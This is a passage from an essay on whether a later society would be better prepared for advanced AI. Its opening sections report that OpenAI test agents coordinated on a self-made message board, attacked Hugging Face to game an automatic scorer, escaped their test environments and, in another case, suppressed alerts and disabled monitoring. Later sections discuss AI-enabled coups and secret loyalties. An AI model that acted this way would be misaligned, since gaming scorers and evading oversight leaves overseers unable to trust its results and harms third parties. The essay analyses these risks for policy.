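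Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises their findings and OpenAI's. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By then, the agents could already produce the answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they hadn't obtained properly.

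OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the hardest 22%. Researchers already knew that AI systems sometimes find unintended ways to earn a reward, and OpenAI had corrected most of the cases it had seen, but it hadn't prevented this one.

OpenAI's monitoring also did not alert the staff running the test. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between the 11th and the 13th. Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until the 20th. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that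 Hugging Face had already done so. The activity that led to the attack began in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

Preparation for superintelligence would have to rely heavily on tests like this one, but in this case the test caused the harm. OpenAI has reported that a mistake in setting up the environment at Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, also let models reach the public internet.

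OpenAI did better at disclosure. It went public the day after it found the evidence, gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and published a 37-page report in August. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have been as open about a failure no outsider had noticed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls it one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also raises a more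 general worry, citing OpenAI's own publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. So a later society could know much more about AI safety than ours and still be less able to control its AI systems.

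### Independent auditing

Outside auditors could help meet several conditions. They let the public check a company's claims, and they can reassure its rivals that it isn't neglecting safety. METR and Redwood's review showed some of the practical limits of auditing. It covered only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

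In November, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations working with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

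In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors access like that of employees, but they are getting less. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but others have made similar criticisms. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects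 the relationships to deepen.

An auditor's freedom to publish bad news matters even more. *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, reports that OpenAI may require Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't make it drop a conclusion for being unfavourable. If so, readers would learn what Apollo concluded, though they might not be able to check the evidence behind it.

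There are also few outside organisations that can rigorously assess the most advanced models, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Good auditors would still need someone to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, makes this point in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the United States Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. Bogen's group warns that companies might gain influence over their auditors and new rules might shield established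 companies from competitors.

### Coordination and the spread of power

Support for outside evaluation is a modest sign of coordination between firms. Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested ideas similar to the bill, and OpenAI links its new assessments to an accord with the White House. But agreeing to an inspection is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than agreeing to fall behind a rival, so these steps don't show that firms would slow down together if they needed to.

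In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill called a joint American and Chinese AI project extremely infeasible politically. He had some hope that this could change, because Egypt and Israel became partners after several wars. He also thinks American and Chinese leaders would dislike an explosion of AI progress, since people at the top of the existing order have the most to lose if it changes.

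His discussion of the spread of power draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about coups that use AI. A leader could make AI systems loyal to himself rather than to the state. Someone could build a secret loyalty into the systems that tests fail to detect. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that plan strategy, attack computers or design weapons. Armed forces could reduce these risks by buying AI from several suppliers, and developers could train systems to obey the law and limit what even their own executives can access.

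Some power was still widely spread in late 2026. A single American state could sue a leading AI company and ask a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blamed on its chatbot. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, which would give them bargaining power in the early stages of very rapid AI progress. These checks may not last. MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies.

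### Gains, revision and the interests of AI systems

Today's AI hasn't produced riches on the scale that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, so nobody has had to decide whether to share them. A better test is whether possible winners will commit to sharing in advance, while not knowing who will win still gives them a reason to. Bostrom and colleagues apply this reasoning to ordinary people too, most of whom would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than gamble on controlling other people's. Without such commitments, AI could widen inequality, as it did between rich countries and emerging economies in the simulation by Gambacorta and colleagues.

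Being able to revise decisions protects a society against lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes extremely hard to reverse. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, as Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to do after 19 years. The period could be measured by the amount of computing done rather than in years, in case AI makes far more happen in a year than it used to. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

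In the Hugging Face case, about six months passed between the first relevant behaviour in May and the announcement of the four assessors in November. Governments often take much longer to change anything. But the attack did limited damage, and a system that could entrench itself within weeks would have left no time for this kind of correction.

We know least about the interests of AI systems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds could suffer without any face or voice to show it, and that developers can create large numbers of agents during training without thinking of them as beings. Nobody knows how sophisticated such an agent can be before it might feel something. If agents like those in the July incident had interests, one badly designed test on that scale could mistreat more than a thousand of them in a week. MacAskill thinks any decision about AI rights should be temporary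 for now, because we don't know enough to get it right. He suggests that good treatment and pay could also make AI systems less inclined to seize power, if they have interests to satisfy.

### Conflicts between the conditions

A government strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could also use that strength against its opponents. Conditional stabilisation might require a single world authority, while continuity calls for avoiding needlessly concentrated power. MacAskill sees the same danger in plans for one leading country or one joint project, which could allow a slower and safer transition but leave a single, extremely powerful body in charge. He prefers versions with internal limits, such as a leading country whose AI is divided among several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a fully global project. Each would make a takeover harder but would also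 let more people obstruct a necessary decision.

MacAskill suggests that citizens with superintelligent advisers could defend their democracy better, but giving AI to everyone would also give it to the few who would use it to do great harm. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one person in ten million would use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction if they could. There would be about a 10% chance of finding such a person among a million users, and there would be about a hundred of them among a billion. Developers could let everyone use most of an AI's abilities and withhold the most dangerous ones, but somebody would then have to decide what to withhold, and would probably keep an unrestricted version.

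Public debate needs information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, but some of that information would also help attackers. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for security reasons, among others, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is citing security honestly.

Sharing gains can also conflict with being able to revise agreements later. A promise to share wealth is worth most if the winner can't escape it, but laws that expire give everyone, including the winner, a chance to reconsider. If an agreement came up for renewal after twenty years, the country with the most powerful AI might no longer need its partners and let it lapse. A society could make a basic guarantee permanent and the other terms temporary, but it would need to choose the permanent part well at the start.

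### Has any society met such a list?

No society has ever met all these conditions, and Britain and the United States industrialised without most of them. An opponent of delay could therefore object that a prohibition lasting until society meets them all would be permanent in practice.

One reply is that the conditions are matters of degree. Bostrom and colleagues' arrows show which way a society should move from wherever it is, and none marks a threshold it must reach before using advanced AI. To compare our civilisation with a later one, we would only need to know which met the conditions more fully. Even that could be difficult, because the conditions conflict. If a society in 2045 coordinated better than ours but had less freedom, people would have to decide how much coordination and freedom each matter before they could say which society was better prepared.

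The reply is less convincing for safety, where small improvements may help little until a society is close to perfection. Suppose people deploy 100 powerful AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Cutting the risk per system to 0.1% reduces it to about 10%. Safety is still a matter of degree in this example, but methods that work 99% of the time aren't nearly good enough.

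The Statement's two conditions, "broad" consensus and "strong" support, set thresholds without specifying how much agreement is enough. Someone has to decide that, and a society that expects to lose a great deal by waiting would have reason to settle for less agreement.

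## Would a later society be better prepared?

The case for waiting depends on a later society meeting more of these conditions than ours does. Time helps with some more than others. Unless something stops their work, researchers will know more about AI in 2045 than they do now. But by then rival states could easily trust each other less, and a country that spreads power widely today might no longer do so.

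Carl Sagan, Bostrom and Ord have all suggested that humanity's wisdom might catch up with its power. The philosopher David Thorstad is unconvinced. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online account of his work, nobody has ever made the argument precisely. For AI, the closest to a precise version is a Forethought research note by Taylor and MacAskill, which compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

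### What changes between 2027 and 2045

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops advanced AI first. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI in any depth, and no binding treaty covers it. AI then improves mainly by rewriting its own software, which is fast because nobody has to build anything physical.

AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or running the factories that make them, but both take longer. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to take over the faster kinds of improvement first. If AI still hasn't transformed the world by 2045, chip production is more likely to drive the final stage. The "takeoff", the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence, would then be slower.

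Taylor and MacAskill think the extra time would help institutions most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as pandemics and great-power war. They expect it to help less with concentration of power, and least with damage to public debate or to people's values. That order makes sense, because almost nobody gains from a pandemic, while people planning a coup expect to gain from it.

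The later dates also allow eight to eighteen more years of science, philosophy and institutional design. In-depth research on some of the threats, including AI-enabled coups, is only a few years old, so a society facing them in 2027 would be relying on very new ideas.

By 2035 or 2045, people would also have used AI widely for years. Officials might use it to make better decisions, but propagandists and people trying to make biological weapons would have it too. Taylor and MacAskill lean only weakly towards thinking the benefits would outweigh the harms.

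Their main reason for pessimism about 2045 is that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. American companies and their allies now lead in AI models and chips. In two decades, China could catch up in both, and it might expand factories faster than the United States if chip production became decisive. A later date also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could strike before superintelligence could help prevent it, though this makes little difference to their totals.

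### How the estimates arise

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it, and all four are conditional on AI itself not having taken over.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything) | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
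| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values holding power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Those people reasoning and bargaining well | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date (0.27 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.29). On MacAskill's figures, it is worth 54% more, and the note rounds the two results to a range of 30–50%. The 2035 future is also worth more than the 2045 future, by 93% on Taylor's figures and 58% on MacAskill's, or roughly 55–90%.

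One of the published products looks wrong. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, and the gap is too large to be rounding. With 0.16, her 2035 future is worth about 75% more than her 2045 one, and the order of the dates stays the same.

Taylor explains her first row in enough detail to rebuild it. It depends on who gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else can resist it. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and China 10%. She puts the risk of a coup or similar seizure of power at 22% if America leads, and the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China does. The total risk is

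0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24

which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. For 2035, the American lead becomes less likely (55%) but also safer (a 10% risk), while the chance of a Chinese lead rises to 30%. The result is about 80%. For 2045, her figures are 35% and 7% for America and 50% for China, which give about 73%, close to the 75% in her table.

On these numbers, American society becomes much better prepared, with its risk falling by two-thirds, but the growing chance of a Chinese lead cancels the gain. If a Chinese lead were only as dangerous as an American one, the same calculation would give 79%, 92% and 94% for the three dates, so each delay would help. The case against 2045 in this row therefore depends on a guess about Chinese politics two decades ahead.

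The other rows affect the result more, but there is less evidence for them. Between 2027 and 2035, the improvement in the first row raises Taylor's product by only 5% and MacAskill's by 8%, while the last two rows together raise them by about 25% and 47%. Taylor describes her figures for those two rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about the last one. By 2045, Taylor's figures fall most in the last row, where she worries about AI changing people's values in ways they would reject on reflection. MacAskill's fall most in the row above, partly because he expects fewer people to hold power if China leads.

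The exercise is mainly useful as a check on the belief that later is simply better. It does not show that 2035 is the best year to aim for.

*Would a Future Civilisation Make Better Use of Advanced AI Than Ours?* leaves out AI takeover, which it argues is less likely if advanced AI arrives later. By then, more people and money would have gone into preventing it. A slower takeoff would also make it easier to supervise stronger AI systems with weaker, trusted ones, because the gap in ability between them would grow more gradually. On the other hand, today's systems may be unusually easy to align because they learn first from human writing. By 2045, developers might have moved to a method that produces less humanlike minds.

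Even a small reduction in the risk of takeover would move 2045 ahead of 2027. MacAskill's products for the two years are only about 2% apart, so it would be enough for the chance of avoiding takeover to rise from, say, 80% to 83%. Overtaking 2035 would be far harder. If that chance were already 80% in 2035, eliminating the risk by 2045 would raise the value of the later future by only 25%, and MacAskill's figures require a 58% increase.

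### When people choose the delay

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim scenario about AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to be ready.

The date falls midway between Taylor and MacAskill's two later scenarios, but their figures don't apply to a deliberate delay. A deliberate delay would still give researchers more time, and people could gain more experience with the AI they already had, but it might make the takeoff faster.

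The danger is that chips accumulate during the delay. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, sets out his reasoning. With more computing power, developers can rely on brute force and need less understanding to build a powerful system. Once built, the system can use all the spare hardware, which gives people less opportunity to respond. A society that paused research until 2040 but kept building data centres could therefore be wiser than ours and still have less time to respond.

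McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each additional year of alignment research before it was built would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, nearly eliminating the risk would take fifty years. He stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. The easiest discoveries may come first, which would make later years less productive, but the number of researchers may grow.

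He also expects alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can experiment on systems more like the dangerous ones. If so, a year of delay shortly before superintelligence would be worth more than a year earlier on. The benefit also depends on people doing the research. If a ban made the subject seem less urgent and funders moved on, research could slow during a fifty-year delay.

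### Learning through gradual use

American manufacturers learned to use electric motors by using them, and some researchers hope society can prepare for advanced AI in a similar way. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has spread to a given extent. People can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or repairing the damage. With forged videos of election candidates, for instance, the threat of prosecution might deter forgers, a way of checking where videos came from could help voters recognise fakes, and a court could order a new vote.

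Adaptation doesn't require stopping the technology from spreading, which becomes harder as more developers learn to build it. But Bernardi and colleagues don't want adaptation to replace restrictions on AI systems. They warn that it can't guarantee safety and shouldn't give developers licence to release whatever they like.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, writes in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the first AI system with a dangerous ability is usually expensive and controlled by few people. The cost then falls, and many others can build or run something similar. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". For example, if a leading laboratory finds that its newest model can discover serious flaws in software, companies can use the interval to find and repair those flaws before other people get similar models.

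A slowdown at the frontier could make this approach work better, since society would catch up with existing abilities before new ones appeared. But the buffer protects people only from those who get the technology later, not from a company that misuses its own system immediately or a system that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

Some preparation for an AI ability can also start before that ability exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, so that people already understand and trust the tools when they are most needed. It also suggests removing rules that needlessly hinder governments from using advanced AI, and starting early on institutions for new problems, such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

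In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the more awkward possibility that society might not prepare seriously until developers were visibly working on the technology, according to *TheCentralArgument Map*, a university diagram of the book's arguments. In that case, starting development earlier would give people more time to prepare. Later events offer some support for this view. OpenAI announced its programme of outside assessments four months after the attack on Hugging Face, although researchers had been warning about badly chosen rewards for many years.

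### Getting the protection first

Bostrom's strategy, differential technological development, is to slow technologies that add to existential risk and speed up those that reduce it, so that protections are in place before they are needed. For AI, this could mean funding alignment and computer security while limiting the largest training runs.

The principle doesn't always favour later AI. Bostrom preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. *Differential technological development: some early thinking* describes a simple model, based on survey estimates, in which faster AI progress could easily lower the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes. The result depends heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values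 would reverse it.

Bostrom separated the speed of progress from its order by imagining a lever, the "macro-structural development accelerator", that speeds up large-scale changes such as technology, economic growth and the evolution of institutions while people's daily lives go on at the usual pace. A child would still take eighteen years to grow up, but in that time she might live through what would otherwise have been a century of invention. He used the lever to ask whether someone who cares about existential risk should pull it.

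For state risks the answer is probably yes, because civilisation would spend less time exposed to them. For step risks it depends on whether preparation requires experience or insight. Bostrom gives the example of a future weapon that would make every later war 10% likely to end in existential catastrophe. Nations would have to learn to live without war, which takes years of experience, so the pace of development should stay as it is. If a problem depends on insight instead, a more capable society might solve it in less time.

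Bostrom thought the transition to machine intelligence depended more on insight and foresight than on experience, since developers may not get a second attempt. The Hugging Face attack suggests they need experience too. Researchers already knew that AI systems could exploit badly designed tests, but OpenAI learned how far hundreds of agents would go only when the attack happened. Those systems were weak enough for people to stop.

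Wealth might also help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that a richer society is willing to give up more for safety, so the danger could rise with development and later fall. A country struggling to feed its people is unlikely to pay for a second team to check every AI system. But willingness to pay doesn't help if a government doesn't see the danger or can't stop the people causing it.

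### More intelligent people first

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present-day researchers could align a superintelligence even with much more time. They hope that people with enhanced intelligence could do it, and that they would recognise when a plan was going to fail before anyone risked the world on it.

One possible method is embryo selection. Parents using IVF would have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated the possible gains. They assumed that the scores of one couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is

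1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

Choosing from a hundred embryos would raise the gain to only about 19 points. The calculation also assumes much better genetic prediction than anyone has achieved. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Ehud Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from ten embryos with the methods of the time. Producing the extraordinary researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would take repeated selection, extensive gene editing or some other technique that doesn't yet exist.

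It would also take a generation. A child born in 2032 would probably not be doing independent research before the late 2050s, so the plan needs either a longer delay than any Taylor and MacAskill consider or a way of enhancing adults.

Bostrom expected better human thinking to speed up many fields at once, including machine intelligence and methods for controlling it, the two main concerns of *Superintelligence*. Enhancing human intelligence could therefore bring the danger closer while improving our ability to deal with it. The long ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would remove most of this problem, but the governments of the next thirty years would have to maintain it without help from people with enhanced intelligence.

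### Which way is democracy going?

Many of the hopes for a later society depend on its political system. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate governments around the world. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. About 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic.

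The population figure depends heavily on India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people and which V-Dem classes as an autocracy that holds elections. Experts may also have become more pessimistic in their ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. These signs could miss less visible damage to courts and newspapers, so the finding doesn't refute the expert ratings. Neither kind of evidence gives reason to expect that democracy will be much healthier in twenty years if people simply wait.

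Long-range political forecasts are unreliable and can prove either too optimistic or too pessimistic. A twenty-year wait starting in 1920 would have ended with most of Europe under dictatorship or foreign occupation, whereas Poland, South Korea and Chile all became democracies in the twenty years after 1975.

Taylor's first row gives some idea of how much this could matter. If American institutions weakened, and the risk under an American lead was still 22% in 2045 instead of 7%, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would fall from about 73% to 67%. If China instead became more open, and the risk under a Chinese lead halved to 25%, the chance would rise to about 85%. Her model is more sensitive to political change in China than in the United States, mainly because it gives a Chinese lead a higher probability by 2045.

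### What governments did with the nuclear warning

Institutions can also fail to use the time they have. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist James Franck and six other scientists on the American bomb project warned their government that it could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for long. They expected an arms race to follow the first use of the bomb unless there was an international agreement.

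Governments responded to such warnings. By March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had produced a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The version that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations that June would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the talks failed. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

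The main warning was correct, and it came with a detailed proposal, but neither side would accept being weaker while it waited for the other to comply. More research would not have solved this. Cooperation improved only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In 1963 they set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test, and in 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. America was slow to take even a precaution it could take alone. President Kennedy ordered code-operated locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, seventeen years after Hiroshima.

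The later institutions helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Yet the number of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. Society was better at managing nuclear weapons in 1985 than in 1946, but it also had far more of them.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, since nuclear weapons don't improve themselves or cure diseases, and companies didn't compete to sell them to the public. But it suggests that decades of delay might achieve little until a frightening event made rivals willing to compromise. With superintelligence, that event might be irreversible, unless weaker systems frightened them first.

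Agreements can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, although the two governments began negotiating about these weapons in 1969.

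## Would a later society have better values?

Arms treaties can limit how governments use weapons without changing what those governments want. What people want matters more as their technology becomes more powerful. A farmer in 1900 who didn't care whether chickens suffered could do limited harm, because factory farming didn't exist. By 2025, factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Better equipment and demand for cheap meat were enough to bring this about, even if farmers became no crueller.

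In their essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that greater power brings out disagreements that hardly matter today. Suppose Anna thinks a good life consists of pleasant experiences and Ben thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Today both would build a hospital. If they could redesign minds, Anna might aim for beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and Ben might think such lives close to worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such people to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. If their paths differ by 10 degrees, they are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but more than 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

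A later civilisation might make far better use of advanced AI than ours if its values were slightly better, or do far more damage if they were slightly worse.

### Better by what standard?

Moral realists think there are facts about what is valuable, regardless of what anyone believes. On this view, a later society has better values than ours if its beliefs are closer to those facts, and everyone alive today could be wrong about which changes in values would be improvements.

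Subjectivists think there are no such facts. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if I prefer it, so a later society has better values only if they are closer to mine. A more sophisticated subjectivist asks what I would prefer if I knew more and had thought carefully, in a way I approve of. By that standard, a society I would now dislike could have better values than ours. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, mostly uses realist language, but notes that a subjectivist can usually replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

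The standard we use to judge values affects how we read history. Most people in today's democracies think values have improved over the past three centuries. But they learned their own values from the societies that resulted, so they would probably see improvement whichever way values had moved. An eighteenth-century bishop who visited modern Europe might see the fall in churchgoing as evidence that values had got worse.

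### Did slavery have to end?

Almost everyone now counts the abolition of slavery as progress, so it is a good test of whether progress comes with time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that slavery could have lasted much longer, perhaps to the present day, if people had made different choices.

*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how, for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all assumed it could not be changed. In the late 1780s, a small group in London began to campaign against it. Within a few years, people all over the country were signing petitions and refusing to buy slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery itself in 1833.

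MacAskill relied heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University. Many people already thought slavery was wrong, so Brown's explanation doesn't begin with that discovery. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he says that people rarely act on such a belief and much more often find excuses. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway.

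In Brown's account, the American Revolution was decisive because it made slavery a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters, though neither side did much about it at first. After the war, the antislavery campaign also served other purposes. Evangelicals hoped it would make piety fashionable, for instance, and Quakers hoped it would strengthen their identity as a group.

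Brown has described the odds in different ways. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely". In *Asterisk*, he said only that they were not inevitable. He is most confident that the movement might never have begun, since nothing like it had existed before. He thinks that once it had begun, laws against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely. MacAskill puts more emphasis on individual activists' choices, and he has also hedged his claim. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as saying that abolition was "at least arguably" contingent to a significant degree.

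### Economic growth and education

The best-known rival explanation comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were on the rise. But research in the 1970s showed that slavery in the Atlantic colonies was still lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Williams's point about free-market ideas has held up better.

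Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. He also doubts that machines would have ended it later. People have kept slaves as servants, soldiers, officials and status symbols, and for sex, so slavery could have survived in an economy that no longer needed slaves in the fields.

Perhaps people turn against cruelty as they become richer and better educated. The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since the 1980s, finds that values tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as societies industrialise and then move into knowledge work. When 80,000 Hours asked Brown whether such a trend could have ended slavery, he rejected the idea outright. The richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery, and ancient Rome was very rich and had many slaves.

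These examples show that wealth isn't enough to end slavery, but it could still contribute. Brown accepts that abolition and industrialisation happened together in Britain, and says historians haven't settled how they were connected. If he had to defend an economic explanation, he would start with the growing political influence of people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves. He now gives eighteenth-century ideas about law and feeling more weight than he did in his book. Abolition could have depended on both such long-term trends and the accident of the American war.

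The spread of abolition to other countries is weaker evidence of a general trend than it looks. Brown thinks no other country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. If he is right, the spread was closer to a single event than to many independent decisions, which would have suggested a common cause. Haiti is hard to reconcile with his view, because enslaved people there began a successful revolution in 1791, sixteen years before Britain banned even the slave trade. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, so this kind of progress can also be reversed.

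Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* makes a different objection, that MacAskill credits moral change with what revolution, war and payments to slaveowners achieved. The British Parliament paid slaveowners £20 million, and American slavery ended only after a civil war. Even if most people come to have better values, they may still have to defeat or buy off those who profit from the worse ones.

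### What abolition implies for waiting

If growth and education tend to improve values, a later society should have better values as long as both continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. They warn that this trend might end once human labour has no economic value. If so, any improvement of this kind has to come before advanced AI, which is a reason to delay it.

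If moral progress depends more on chance and effort, time alone does much less. Thirty more years would give more opportunities to reformers, but also to people with terrible ideas. Brown thinks his view should give people hope, because it means the outcome depends on what they do. On his account, delay would help most with a cause that already has a movement behind it. He also thinks one movement can make others more likely, as the campaign against slavery did for the women's rights movement.

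Some future victims may not be able to help their own cause. Forethought observes that much past progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. Abolition is mildly encouraging, since most British campaigners had never been slaves. But enslaved people could at least rebel, and they could tell others what had happened to them, as the former slave Olaudah Equiano did in a bestselling book of 1789.

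### Can values drift?

The economist Robin Hanson has a more pessimistic theory, which he calls cultural drift. He thinks cultures evolve somewhat like species. For most of history there were thousands of small, poor cultures. One that adopted harmful habits was likely to suffer famine or defeat, and its neighbours could learn from its mistakes or take its land. This process was brutal, but it removed harmful habits.

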